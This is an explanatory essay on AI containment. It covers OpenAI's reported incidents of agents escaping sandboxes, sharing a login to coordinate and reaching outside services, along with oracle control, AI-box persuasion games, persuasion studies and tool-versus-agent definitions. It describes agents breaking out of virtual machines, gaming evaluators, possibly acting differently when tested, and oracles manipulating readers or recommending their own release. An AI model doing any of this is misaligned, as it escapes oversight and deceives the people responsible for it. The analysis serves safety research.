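The results are still OpenAI's account of its own security. The company claims that it can always prevent a model from accessing the real internet without authorisation, and that its monitors currently catch every attempt to bypass the restrictions. The first claim is hard to reconcile with the external connections unless every flaw in them has been found. The second depends on OpenAI knowing about every attempt. Diario TI reports that outside evaluators have not verified all the fixes, and OpenAI concedes that more capable models may find weaknesses that its current ones missed.

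Repeated testing is a sensible response to that last problem. By 18 November, when the offline rule was still in force, OpenAI was describing its red-teaming (deliberate attacks on its own defences) as continuous. It also wrote that it had learned in July why it should not rely on sandboxing alone. It now monitors its frontier models in most settings, including every internal use that involves tools.

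Anthropic had restricted live internet access earlier in October, but reports differ on what the restriction covers. Punto Informatico compares it to OpenAI's decision about training, while TechCentral.ie describes it as applying to internal evaluations. The difference matters because a company could run all its tests offline and still train a model on the live web.

### Skipped precautions or new capabilities?

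An anonymous OpenAI security engineer complained in September that almost everything he posted on X drew five to ten comments saying he couldn't secure a sandbox or asking why the company couldn't just disconnect the model. UNN's *OpenAI will no longer train its AI models on the open internet* quotes his answer that training runs need access to many resources and tools, and that thousands of researchers are constantly creating, changing and testing the environments. About a month later, OpenAI did roughly what the commenters had asked for, but it first had to build a substitute for the internet.

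His critics have a good deal of evidence that OpenAI skipped basic precautions, and it did not take a brilliant model to expose any of the lapses. OpenAI gave many separate workloads the same login to Artifactory, so agents could leave notes for each other without breaking into anything. It had monitors that read models' reasoning and used them on many training runs, but not on the July evaluations. The on-call staff let a run continue after tracing suspicious activity to it. In September someone had misconfigured a network service.

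OpenAI instead concludes that models have become good enough to find and combine flaws that nobody knew about. The best evidence is from July, when OpenAI blocked the routes it knew of and the agents found new ones within about a day of the restart. The October exercise also supports this conclusion, since the agents escaped from virtual machines, which are a standard way to contain untrusted code. But those agents had source code and orders to break out, which an ordinary model in training would not have.

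The two explanations are compatible, and the July break-in depended on both. If the staff had stopped the run on 27 June and worked out what was happening, there would probably have been no break-in, however skilled the agents were. But the same lapses would have done less harm if the models had been weaker. A shared login or a badly configured service can go unnoticed for years if nobody is looking for it, but OpenAI had placed thousands of persistently searching agents within reach of such flaws. The company's technical report similarly warns that such agents may find and abuse a single misconfiguration in an otherwise perfect environment.

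A physical air gap would have changed the outcome in July, because Artifactory would have had no internet connection for the agents to use. The agents might still have used Artifactory to organise themselves and gained control of OpenAI's research cluster, if the cluster was on the same side of the gap. This is a thought experiment, since nobody has reported testing models like these behind a strict air gap. It is also hard to count how often logical isolation has worked, because training runs that stay inside their sandboxes don't get news coverage.

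### What an offline test can miss

The main scientific objection to isolation is that an offline test may not show how a system will behave once it is connected. The setting appears to matter a lot. After July, OpenAI measured how readily a model would try to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that this tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the scaffold and standing instructions that ChatGPT uses. This is reassuring about ChatGPT, but if changing the scaffold and instructions can make that much difference, switching from a stored copy of the web to the real one might also change the model's behavior, for better or worse.

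A model might also notice that the web around it is a copy, because stored pages do not change and no stranger ever replies. The agents in July spent enormous effort reasoning about how OpenAI would score them, so some models may well reason about this too. Such a model could behave well offline because it suspects a test, or recklessly because it thinks nothing there is real. In its September guidelines, summarised by The Indian Express, OpenAI asks developers to track whether models recognise that they are being tested, which is useful but does not make the test more realistic.

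A stored copy of the web also has gaps. OpenAI sells a related feature, offline web search in ChatGPT, and warns on its help page that the search may fail when a user needs a specific page that the company has not stored. It recommends other methods for work that needs real-time information. The collection OpenAI uses for training may be much better, but no stored copy will contain everything a task might need.

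These gaps could affect safety as well as skill. The agent of 8 May tried to break out after finding that its task needed files it could not reach, and the agent of 20 September tried after its search tool failed. During the Hugging Face incident, 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among the 198, out of 898 in the test, that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved. Isolation creates more such tasks whenever a designer forgets that an answer is on the live web. If training then rewards whatever gets the task done, an agent may be rewarded for getting around the boundary. OpenAI is trying to address this by cleaning up its training tasks and rewarding models that report a broken task or stop safely.

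OpenAI's broader answer to the realism problem is to loosen the isolation in stages. A model starts in the sandboxed research environment, then goes to OpenAI's employees and finally to customers, with a safety review before each move. Evidence about its behaviour on the live internet can then accumulate gradually. UNN, citing TechCrunch, notes that it remains unknown how well offline training works compared with training on the open web. Since most evaluations now take place offline, a new model's first long exposure to the real internet may come when OpenAI's staff start using it for their work.

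## What dangers remain when a system may only answer questions?

A system that can only answer questions cannot move money, delete files or break into another company's servers by itself. Assistant-only deployment also prevents it from taking many actions quickly without a person looking at them. If a person had needed to read and type in each step of the July break-in, the attack would have taken far longer, and somebody would probably have asked what it was for.

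A system that may only answer questions can still affect the world through its readers, who mostly ask questions because they intend to use the answers. A reader may act on bad advice in good faith or want help with something harmful. An answer can also change the thing it describes. If a trusted system forecasts that a bank will fail, depositors may withdraw their money and make the forecast come true.

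### Controlling an oracle

In their 2012 paper, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom considered an oracle that might be much more intelligent than the people questioning it. They discussed ways to limit its abilities, knowledge and goals, and found a weakness in each.

| Method | Aim | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| Physical isolation, with no control of machinery | Prevent direct action | The answers still reach people, and people are open to manipulation |
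| Narrow output, such as plain text or only "yes" and "no" | Leave little room for manipulation | The less the oracle can express, the less useful it is |
| Limited information about the world | Make it harder to plan or to manipulate anyone | A very intelligent system may infer a lot from very little, and ignorance makes its answers worse |
| Resetting its memory after each answer | Prevent plans that span many conversations | The people asking questions still remember, and one answer may do the damage |
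| A simulated world in which to watch it | Expose bad aims before they matter | It may realise that the world is simulated and behave well until it gets out |
| A goal of answering accurately and nothing else | Remove any reason to do harm | Such a goal is hard to specify, and control over the world could help to achieve it |

"Thinking Inside the Box" concluded that an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. Some methods of controlling an oracle work better in combination. For example, if a manipulative oracle has narrow output and is regularly reset, it has only one short message to work with and can't remember what succeeded last time.

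Bostrom pointed out that an oracle with the goal of accuracy could improve its accuracy by making the world easier to predict. This objection is the least obvious, because accuracy sounds like a harmless goal. Suppose an oracle forecasts the price of bread every month and earns more reward the closer it gets. It would earn the most if the price never moved, so if a minister asked it about food policy, its reward would favor recommending price controls. The recommendation might look sensible, and nobody would have given the oracle a goal of deceiving anyone.

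An oracle has a reason to make later questions easier to answer only if it cares about its rewards for them. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) therefore requires the reward in one of its designs to be episodic, meaning that the system cares only about the reward for its next answer. Such an oracle gains nothing from a stable bread price next month, because it doesn't care about next month's forecast. It could still try to influence the reader within a single answer.

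### Persuading the reader

Yudkowsky used role-play games to test the claim that a gatekeeper could always just say no. After the second game, he wrote down a protocol that requires the gatekeeper to keep talking for at least two hours but allows any means of resistance, including refusing to be convinced. The person playing the AI may not offer real money or make real threats. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing the wrong words doesn't count as a win, because the gatekeeper has to decide voluntarily to let the AI out.

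Yudkowsky won three of five games. He won the first two, in 2002, when he had promised to pay the gatekeepers $10 and $20 if they held out. *AI-box experiment* quotes him on three later games, with up to $5,000 at stake, of which he won the first and lost the other two. His policy was to play only against people who advocated boxing and said they could not imagine an AI persuading them. According to Bloom and Multicore, Corwin's 26 games had no time limit, and Corwin approached the gatekeepers himself.

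Yudkowsky himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". Because the conversations are secret, outsiders can't tell whether the winning arguments would have worked on a real guard. A gatekeeper who gave in lost at most some money, while a real one might be risking a catastrophe. The protocol also helps the AI player in ways that a company would not. It bars the gatekeeper from consulting friends, and if the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the player can declare that the AI has supplied one. On the other hand, a person played the AI, and a real superintelligence might be more persuasive. The games are good evidence against the claim that no gatekeeper would ever give in, but they don't show how often a trained one would.

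*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides much better evidence on how persuasive AI is in general. It reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either a person or an AI whose task was to argue for it, and then rated it again. They weren't told which kind of partner they had. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers compared the change in ratings with the change after a non-political chat.

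| Persuader | Average shift towards the proposal, in points |
|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and message length | about 10 |
| AI without those limits | about 13 |

The human experts had strong incentives to do well. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. To coach them, Hackenburg and colleagues let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. This narrowed the gap with the AI but did not close it. Among people who initially opposed the proposal, 48 percent of those who conversed with the AI ended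 up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 percent for the different groups of human persuaders.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it supplies. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the AI only matched the coached debaters. An operator could put the same limits on an oracle, but they would not make it a weak persuader, because those debaters were some of the best in the world and had trained against the AI.

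Unlike gatekeepers, these people were volunteers in an online study. They had no duty to resist, and nobody had warned them that their partner might be a machine with hidden aims. Moving someone's opinion on a policy by 13 points is also different from getting a guard to break the one rule they are employed to enforce. A fourth experiment did measure an action, though it involved very little money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to a charity, and those who talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more than a comparison group, while those who talked to professional fundraisers gave about 7 pence more.

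The AI's effect on people's opinions also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, by which time the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A gatekeeper, though, would talk to the same system every day, and Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or add to it. The system would also have time to earn trust. One tactic on Bloom and Multicore's list is for the system to predict a disaster correctly and then claim that it could have prevented the disaster if someone had let it out.

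### Answers that are hard to check

A reader who can check an answer doesn't need to trust the system that gave it. If an oracle gives 83 times 97 as the factorization of 8,051, one multiplication shows whether it is right, whatever the oracle's goals. The same is true of a mathematical proof written in a form that a simple program can verify.

Plans are much harder to check. If a hospital reorganises its wards on an AI's advice, the results may take years to appear, and nobody will see how a different plan would have turned out. Long programs fall somewhere in between. Tests can show that a program does what it should in the cases tested, but not that it does nothing else, and one line out of 100,000 could contain a harmful flaw. Even experts miss such flaws. The bugs that OpenAI's models found in October included some in the Linux kernel, whose public code experts have reviewed for decades.

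When checking takes effort, people often seem to rely on the answer anyway. Hackenburg and colleagues ran the persuaders' claims through an automated fact-checking system and compared the results with what participants thought of their partners. The share of a partner's claims that were false was almost uncorrelated with participants' sense that the partner had "lied or made things up" (a correlation of 0.05). False claims were as strongly associated as true ones with participants' feeling that they had learned a lot. Nobody had asked these participants to look for errors, so the finding is about how much people trust an AI or a stranger by default. A paid reviewer with time and reference works should do better.

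Results were more encouraging in a laboratory trial where people had to live with the consequences of advice. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave some beginners access to language models for eight weeks of practical work. On one task, the models frequently recommended the wrong materials. The beginners who used them submitted their first requests sooner than those without AI but were no more likely to request the right materials. Over the eight weeks, however, their opinion of the models' helpfulness fell, while the beginners without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them.

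Readers can learn from a failed experiment that they trusted an answer too much, but a plausible paragraph about policy gives them no such feedback. If this explains the difference between the two studies, human review will be weakest for advice whose results are slow or ambiguous, which includes a lot of advice on strategy and policy.

A questioner can sometimes arrange for better feedback. If the question is which of several research projects to fund, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest funding the one the oracle recommends and another chosen at random, then rewarding the oracle according to how much better its choice did. They also recommend breaking a large question into small ones and verifying each answer before asking the next. Suppose that any five-bit message is safe, but the question has 1,024 possible answers, which takes ten bits. Someone might ask one oracle for the first half of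 the answer and another for the second. If nobody can verify the first half by itself before asking for the second, the two oracles could each contribute half of a harmful message.

### Advice to give the system more freedom

A tool that can only answer questions can still recommend that people let it act. In *Tools want to become agents*, Armstrong imagines asking a tool for the best plan to achieve some goal with its owner's resources. The best plan would make the most effective use of those resources, including the AI itself, which may be more capable than anything else the owner has. So for almost any goal, he argues, the best plan would be to turn the tool into an agent that pursues the goal. The plan would not have to be explicit about this. It could be a complicated scheme that has the same result as a side effect, or one that leaves people constantly consulting the tool and always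 following its advice.

The argument is better than its title suggests, because it doesn't depend on the tool wanting anything. A chatbot with no goals might tell someone with 10,000 unsorted emails to connect it to the mailbox because that is good advice. But the argument relies on several premises, and Armstrong calls it "somewhat weaker" than a similar one about other systems.

A tool can recommend giving itself more power only if it considers plans that involve itself. One commenter on the post gives the example of Google Maps, which does not send a driver to Timbuktu when asked for the way to Tunbridge Wells. A route planner searches only over roads, so it cannot recommend more power for itself. This limit protects narrow tools well, but not language models that can discuss any subject, including themselves.

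For a tool to recommend turning itself into an agent, it also has to rank plans by effectiveness alone. If the ranking heavily penalizes a loss of human control, that plan may no longer rank first. It is hard to define the penalty so that it also covers indirect losses of control, such as growing dependence on the tool's advice. Another commenter proposes giving the tool a limited task, "do x and stop". Someone points out in reply that a tool can suggest a plan and stop, as instructed, and the plan can still turn it into an agent.

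Finally, a person has to accept the plan. If the tool openly asks for more access, the owner can refuse, and assistant-only deployment works as intended. The restriction gives less protection when the request is buried in a long plan that the owner can't fully check, or when the owner agrees that more access is a good idea. One commenter asks how anyone would stop people from making a tool more agent-like when "each little bit seems like a good idea at the time", and the economic case for agents gives people many reasons to do so.

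### Readers who want to do harm

The discussion so far has assumed that the reader means well. A reader who intends harm still has to do the work by hand, and how much protection that gives depends on how difficult the work is.

Hong and colleagues measured this for laboratory biology. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and set them tasks that together model the production of a virus. Half could use the internet but no AI. The other half could also use the best models available from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in mid-2025, with the safety filters switched off. Everyone worked without human guidance for up to 39 four-hour sessions.

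Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2 percent), as did 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 27 percent with AI and 12 percent without. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching someone do them.

This doesn't show that the AI was useless, because so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. The group with AI got further at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked, and 69 percent of them completed the task of growing cells, compared with 55 percent of the others. The researchers also pooled all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible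 range from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both no effect and a fairly large one.

AI helps beginners much more with computer-based tasks than with laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to language models raised beginners' accuracy on computer-based biology tasks from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. The contrast suggests that much of the protection in the laboratory trial came from the difficulty of practical work, which assistant-only deployment leaves to the person. Someone who wants harmful software faces no such barrier, since they can copy it from a chat window and run it.

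The models in the trial are also more than a year old. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a good estimate of the worst newer models could do, or of the effect of better tools built around them. A novice in 2026 may get better instructions and know better how to ask for them, though laboratory skill still takes practice.

### An oracle with nothing to gain from its readers

Misuse depends on the reader's intentions, which an oracle's design cannot change. But a designer can try to remove the oracle's own incentive to manipulate the reader. Armstrong and O'Rourke propose a counterfactual oracle, which receives a reward only when nobody reads its answer.

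Each question starts a new episode. After the oracle answers, there is a small random chance that its answer is erased. If it isn't erased, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and people then read the answer. If it is erased, no person ever sees it, but an automatic system keeps a copy, compares it with what later happens in the world and rewards the oracle for its accuracy.

Let F be the quantity that the oracle has to forecast and o its answer. One suitable score is

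S(F, o) = −(F − o)²,

which is zero for a perfect forecast and negative for any other. The reward is I × S(F, o), where I is 1 if the answer is erased and 0 if people read it. If p is the probability of erasure, and F has an average of m and a variance of v when nobody reads the answer, then

expected reward = −p × [v + (m − o)²].

The oracle can change only o, because m describes a world in which nobody has read its answer. It therefore does best by answering m. A score that is maximised by an honest estimate of the average is called a proper scoring rule.

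Take a share that will trade at £60 in three months if nobody sees a forecast. Once a forecast is public, traders respond to it. Armstrong and O'Rourke used a simple rule for this in an experiment with fictional companies' profits: the result is 70 percent of what it would have been plus 60 percent of the forecast. Applied to the share, a published forecast of £60 produces a price of

0.7 × 60 + 0.6 × 60 = £78.

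An ordinary oracle, whose reward depends on the accuracy of its published forecasts, would therefore do badly by answering £60 and best by answering £105, since 0.7 × 60 + 0.6 × 105 = 105. That forecast would be exactly right, but £45 of the price would exist only because the oracle published the forecast.

Now suppose that the oracle is counterfactual and that one answer in a hundred is erased. If it answers £105, the forecast still comes true in the other 99 episodes, but the oracle isn't scored on them. In the erased episode the share trades at £60, and the score is −(60 − 105)² = −2,025. If it answers £60, it loses nothing in any episode, so the self-fulfilling forecast scores worse.

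The same reasoning applies to attempts to escape. The oracle has nothing to gain from writing a message that persuades someone to release it, because its episode ends with a reward of zero before anyone can read the message.

The published forecast of £60 is still wrong, because the price goes to £78. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's experiment, a small neural network learned to predict the profits of 26 companies, and its error fell to zero when nobody read the answer but not when people did. Users have to treat the answer as what would have happened if the oracle had not answered, which is what they need from a warning. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people want predictions of risk to be self-negating, meaning that the warning leads somebody to prevent the harm. An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its published forecasts would lose reward for a successful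 warning, whereas a counterfactual oracle would not.

The design also requires an automatic scoring system that is impossible to manipulate. If an answer is erased, nobody may ask a second oracle the same question and read its answer, because the first oracle might then predict a world that the second has influenced. The oracle learns only from erased episodes, so the rarer they are, the more slowly it improves. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which erasures occur only in the oracle's planning model of the world, so users lose no real answers. The design also assumes that the oracle pursues the reward its designers chose, and ensuring this is a separate problem from choosing a good reward.

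The oracle cannot forecast how people will react to its own answer, because it always predicts as if nobody will read that answer. It can predict whether a medical treatment will work only if someone tests the treatment in the erased episodes and produces a result to score. Requests for a plan, an essay or a program are harder still, because somebody usually has to read or carry out a plan to score it, and nobody may do either in an erased episode. The design therefore suits forecasts of things a machine can measure, which leaves out most of what people ask chatbots for.

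## Where does a tool end and an agent begin?

A counterfactual oracle still pursues a reward, which its designers have to arrange so that it cannot profit from manipulating its readers. Karnofsky thought that developers could avoid this problem by building a system that pursues nothing. He made the case in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, the research group since renamed MIRI, and a forum post titled *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reprints the relevant part. It describes a tool and an agent as programs that begin in the same way:

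1. Both calculate which action A would maximise some parameter P, based on an existing data set D.
2. The tool then summarises the calculation for its user, including what A is, what it would probably lead to along the way, and which other actions would score well. The agent executes A.

Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps. It scores several routes on things like distance and likely traffic, then displays the best. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings and get another. The program may misinterpret a question and rank the wrong route first, but it has no reason to trick anyone, because it isn't trying to maximise anything by getting the driver to obey. Karnofsky thought this set a tool apart from an oracle, which he understood as an agent locked in a box.

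Karnofsky's argument assumes that programmers can separate the code that scores actions from the code that carries them out. They could then replace the second part with code that displays the results. He pointed out that most software already allowed this. IBM's Watson, which played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could just as well have listed its top answers with their scores. He also suspected, without being highly confident, that any intelligence has to consider and score its options before acting on one.

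Critics had told him that a tool might need to gather data, which is a kind of action. He answered that a tool treats its data as fixed and can explain what other data would be useful for people to collect. People might also let the tool take a few simple, safe actions, such as querying a Google service, and gradually stop reviewing the steps that had proved reliable.

### The replies of 2012

Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* examines pseudocode that Karnofsky wrote in a discussion with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The code predicts the outcome of every possible action, scores each outcome and selects the action with the highest score. The final line reports that action to the user. Replacing "report" with "execute" in that line would turn the tool into an agent.

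Yudkowsky objected that no program can check every possible action, so a general planner would need very clever ways to search. Mathematicians and programmers took about 30 years to find a method that solves any position of a Rubik's Cube in at most 20 moves. A planner that could do better than people at such problems would have to do original research and write its own programs, so step 1 is much less passive than it sounds.

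He found the reporting step just as troublesome. If someone asked the chess computer Deep Blue why they should move a pawn, the full answer would be a tree of billions of possible move sequences. Programmers could require understandable plans, but then the system would have to model the user and choose the explanation that had the right effect on the user's beliefs, which would make displaying a plan an action too.

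Armstrong reached a similar conclusion in *Tools versus agents*. The best plan for ending disease would probably be a long series of emails, research grants and computer commands, and people would depend on the tool's summary to understand it. They couldn't teach the tool to summarise by picking the better of two summaries, because they wouldn't understand the plan being summarised. Armstrong also argued that a tool would favour plans that people would keep following until it was too late to stop. A plan to murder people one at a time would score badly, because its users would stop after the first few deaths.

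One commenter replied that a tool is designed to report correctly which plans would give the highest P, not to choose the report that would maximise P. This is a good answer for Google Maps, whose calculation doesn't include the driver's reaction to the display. It is weaker for a plan that people must carry out over several years, because a planner that ignored their reactions would produce bad plans.

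Yudkowsky also disputed the claim that software normally makes suggestions. Computers reallocate memory without a user's approval, cars adjust their own fuel mix, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. People overestimate how much software needs approval because they notice only the programs with screens.

Karnofsky's premise has turned out to be partly right for language models. The scaffold is separate from the model, so a developer can choose whether to display an output or run it. But a language model doesn't produce the readable table of every action and its score that was supposed to make a tool transparent. The output can also be the same text whether it is displayed or run. Karnofsky's line between tool and agent therefore exists, but the developer draws it in ordinary code outside the model.

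### Four criteria

Karnofsky distinguishes tools from agents by who executes the output. There are at least three other criteria, and a regulator who adopted one of them would have to inspect something different.

- Execution: a system is an agent if software carries out its outputs, and a tool if a person does. A rule based on this would govern permissions, meaning which actions a company may connect to a model.
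- Loop: a system is an agent if it makes tool calls in a loop until it reaches a goal, which is Willison's definition. This would govern the scaffold, and so would often apply to companies that build products on somebody else's model.
- Adaptation: a system is an agent if it would behave differently when its actions had different effects. This would govern behaviour, which someone would have to test.
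- Training: a system is an agent if its training rewarded what its outputs brought about in the world. This would govern the developer's methods, and it is the criterion that consequence-invariant training is meant to keep a system clear of.

The adaptation criterion comes from Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, who illustrate it with a mouse. The mouse stands in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so it ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is

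0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

compared with 0.30 if it goes left. Now suppose that the ice gets worse, and the mouse ends up where it meant to go only a quarter of the time. Going right now gives

0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30.

If the ice is changed so that setting off to the left makes a mouse slip to the right, a mouse that knows about the change will set off left to go right. A clockwork mouse that always runs right would have done equally well on the original ice, but it isn't an agent because it would not adapt to the change.

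The same method can reveal what an agent wants. An experimenter changes one part of the situation at a time and watches whether the agent's rule for choosing changes. The mouse responds to the state of the ice only because the mouse's position determines whether it gets the cheese. If the experimenter makes the cheese independent of the mouse's position, the mouse no longer has a reason to care about the ice, though it would still have a reason to care about anything it valued for its own sake.

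Under this definition, a thermostat is not an agent, because it would carry on as before if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. But the thermostat and its design process together are an agent, because the designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring. Kenton and colleagues likewise treat the training process in reinforcement learning as an agent, but generally not the trained system, because its rule for choosing actions no longer changes.

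Language models are harder to classify. Kenton and colleagues count humans as agents because people usually adapt when told that their actions have new consequences. Similarly, a capable language model will probably stop using an "archive" button if its prompt says the button now deletes files, even though nobody has retrained it. On a natural reading of the definition, that makes the model an agent at least some of the time.

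Whether the method finds an agent can also depend on how the investigator describes the situation. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that Kenton and colleagues never define which variables count as "mechanisms", the settings that an experimenter changes, such as how slippery the ice is. Essentially the same causal model can be written with or without mechanism variables, and the algorithm finds an agent in one version but not the other. The newer paper avoids this problem by defining its own measure on ordinary causal models, and it describes the earlier algorithm as theoretical rather than practical. Kenton and colleagues also report that their algorithm fails when a person and a robot share exactly the same goal, because it assigns all their decisions to a single agent. This would be awkward for regulating assistants, since the algorithm would count a perfectly helpful assistant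 and its user as one agent.

### Five hard cases

By all four criteria, a pocket calculator is a tool and the AI systems that broke into Hugging Face are agents, but the criteria give conflicting answers for many systems in between. Some of the answers below are judgements, particularly for adaptation, which nobody appears to have tested on products like these.

| Case | Execution | Loop | Adaptation | Training |
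|---|---|---|---|---|
| A route planner obeyed by thousands of drivers | Tool: the drivers steer | Tool: no tool calls | Tool if its rules are fixed; agent if its operator keeps retraining it on the resulting traffic | Tool if programmers wrote the scoring; agent if shorter journeys earned it rewards |
| A chatbot whose code the user runs unread | Tool: the user runs the code | Tool | Probably an agent: it would write different code if told that a command had changed | Agent if it earned rewards for code that worked |
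| A research assistant that can only read web pages | Agent: software sends its page requests | Agent | Probably an agent: it tries other searches when one fails | Agent if it earned rewards for what its searches found |
| An agent that asks approval for each step | Agent: software carries out the approved steps | Agent | Probably an agent: the approver is part of its situation | Agent if it earned rewards for completing tasks |
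| A chat model placed in a ten-line loop | Agent | Agent | Much the same as before | Same as before |

The last row explains most of the disagreement. Ten lines of code turn a chat model from a tool into an agent under the execution and loop criteria, because those criteria describe the software around the model. The code lets the model see the results of its actions and respond to them, but it doesn't change the model's training, and the model already had the disposition to respond. In the terms used earlier, execution and loop are about a system's role, while adaptation and training provide evidence about its motivation. A misaligned system needs both a bad aim and some means of acting on it, so a regulator who checks only the role or only the motivation will miss part of the danger.

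The execution criterion counts the chatbot as a tool, even though nobody reads the code it writes before running it, and counts the system that asks for approval as an agent, even though a person decides on every step. Karnofsky assumed that whoever carries out a plan has also considered it, which isn't true in these cases. Assistant-only deployment depends on whether a person reads the output and decides, so it includes the agent that asks for approval, as long as the approver is paying attention, and excludes the chatbot.

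The approver may also influence what the agent proposes. Kenton and colleagues analyse a system whose decisions a human can override, and find that it would generally do worse if it ignored how the overriding works. Under the adaptation criterion, asking for permission is an action with consequences like any other, so an agent that has earned rewards for finished tasks could learn to propose steps that its reviewer tends to approve, or to describe them in a way that gets them approved.

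Karnofsky would probably have called the research assistant a tool, since looking up web pages resembles the simple queries he was willing to allow. The training run of 20 September, in which a model doing ordinary research reached an outside chatbot, shows why this is risky. Some websites also do things when an assistant requests a page, so whether it "only reads" depends partly on the website.

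None of the four criteria measures how many people follow a system's advice. The route planner can count as a tool under all four, yet it may affect more people than any other system in the table. If it sends thousands of cars down the same quiet street, the residents will have a traffic jam that no driver intended.

Retraining makes the route planner more like an agent, and designers can easily overlook this. Kenton and colleagues discuss a similar problem with systems that recommend content. Such a system might nudge its users towards extreme opinions because people with extreme opinions are easier to predict. Earlier research proposed rewarding the system for clicks predicted by a model of the user, instead of real clicks, so that it would gain nothing by changing anyone's mind. But developers usually build that model from records of how people reacted to past recommendations, so the recommendations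 still adapt to how people are influenced, and the design may not be safe. A route planner that learns from the traffic it has caused could similarly come to steer traffic.

Training is the hardest criterion to check from outside, because two chatbots that look identical may have been trained differently. The criterion also needs a more precise definition. If human raters scored a model's answers, their approval was an effect of those answers on people, but it is debatable whether that counts as an "outcome in the world". If it does, many chatbots with no tools would count as agents.

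### Two ways of setting the question aside

Some philosophers argue that AI systems are tools regardless of the software around them. In *AI is not an agent*, Margaryan (2025) defends this view against the historian Yuval Harari, who calls AI an agent because it can make decisions and invent ideas by itself. Margaryan argues that an agent acts with forethought and intention, regulates its own conduct and reflects on itself, and that current machines can't do these things. She cites the philosophers Josiah Ober and John Tasioulas, who argue that developers should build AI systems as intelligent tools that help people flourish, not as proxies for human agency.

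This position combines a claim about what AI is with a claim about what it should be. The first claim is plausible under Margaryan's definition, but it doesn't help much in judging how dangerous a system is. OpenAI's agents took control of machines at another company, and they would have done the same damage whether or not they had intentions in the full human sense. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, whose proposal appears below, define AI agents without requiring humanlike mental states. They and Margaryan could agree on every fact about a system and still disagree about whether to call it an agent.

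The claim about what AI should be is more useful. If a bank's AI system refuses someone a loan, the bank can excuse itself by saying "the agent decided". Calling the system a tool makes it natural to ask who chose it, who set it up and who ought to have checked it. It also gives designers a reason to keep people in charge of goals even where a machine would perform the steps well. Margaryan adds that people can also become too dependent on tools, so the label alone doesn't preserve anyone's judgement. Developers who agree that AI should remain a tool must still decide which actions it may take without asking, so they still need the execution criterion.

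Engineers have a more practical reason not to worry about the word "agent". In *Agent Safety is a Box*, Brooker accepts a version of Willison's definition but focuses on side effects, such as changing a file or making a payment. He argues that running a model has no side effects by itself, so an agent's safety depends on controlling its tools. Brooker works on agents at Amazon Web Services, which sells the kind of control he recommends.

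His "box" is a layer of fixed rules outside the model. The agent runs in an isolated environment that can send data only to a gateway, which checks every tool call before passing it on. One rule might cap refunds at the purchase price and allow only one per order. The company then knows the most it can lose on refunds, whatever a customer types and however the model interprets it. It can rely on that limit without deciding whether the system is an agent.

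The approach works well for refunds because a programmer can state exactly what a bad refund is. A rule that recognises a bad edit to a large program is harder to write. The box also depends on the tools inside it doing only what they should. Brooker mentions this condition in a footnote, but it was central to the July break-in, where the agents got out through Artifactory, a service that OpenAI had provided. A rule about side effects also doesn't cover what a system tells people, so an engineer who cared only about side effects would consider the route planner perfectly safe. Brooker acknowledges that what a system tells people matters too, though it isn't his subject.

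### Degrees instead of a line

If no single criterion gives acceptable answers, a regulator could ask how much of an agent a system is instead of whether it is one. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) rate systems on four scales. Autonomy is how far a system acts without outside direction. Efficacy is how much it can change its surroundings and how much those surroundings matter to people. Goal complexity runs from a single direct aim to goals the system sets for itself, and generality runs from one task to every mental task people can do.

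The autonomy scale is adapted from the six levels of driving automation published by the Society of Automotive Engineers. The "principal" is whoever the system works for.

| Level | What the system does |
|---|---|
| A.0 | Acts only as the principal dictates |
| A.1 | Automates a single task, with direct oversight of everything else |
| A.2 | Automates a range of tasks while the principal stays ready to take over |
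| A.3 | Does most tasks independently but needs input for critical decisions |
| A.4 | Does all tasks independently in certain circumstances, with oversight outside them |
| A.5 | Does all tasks without oversight or control |

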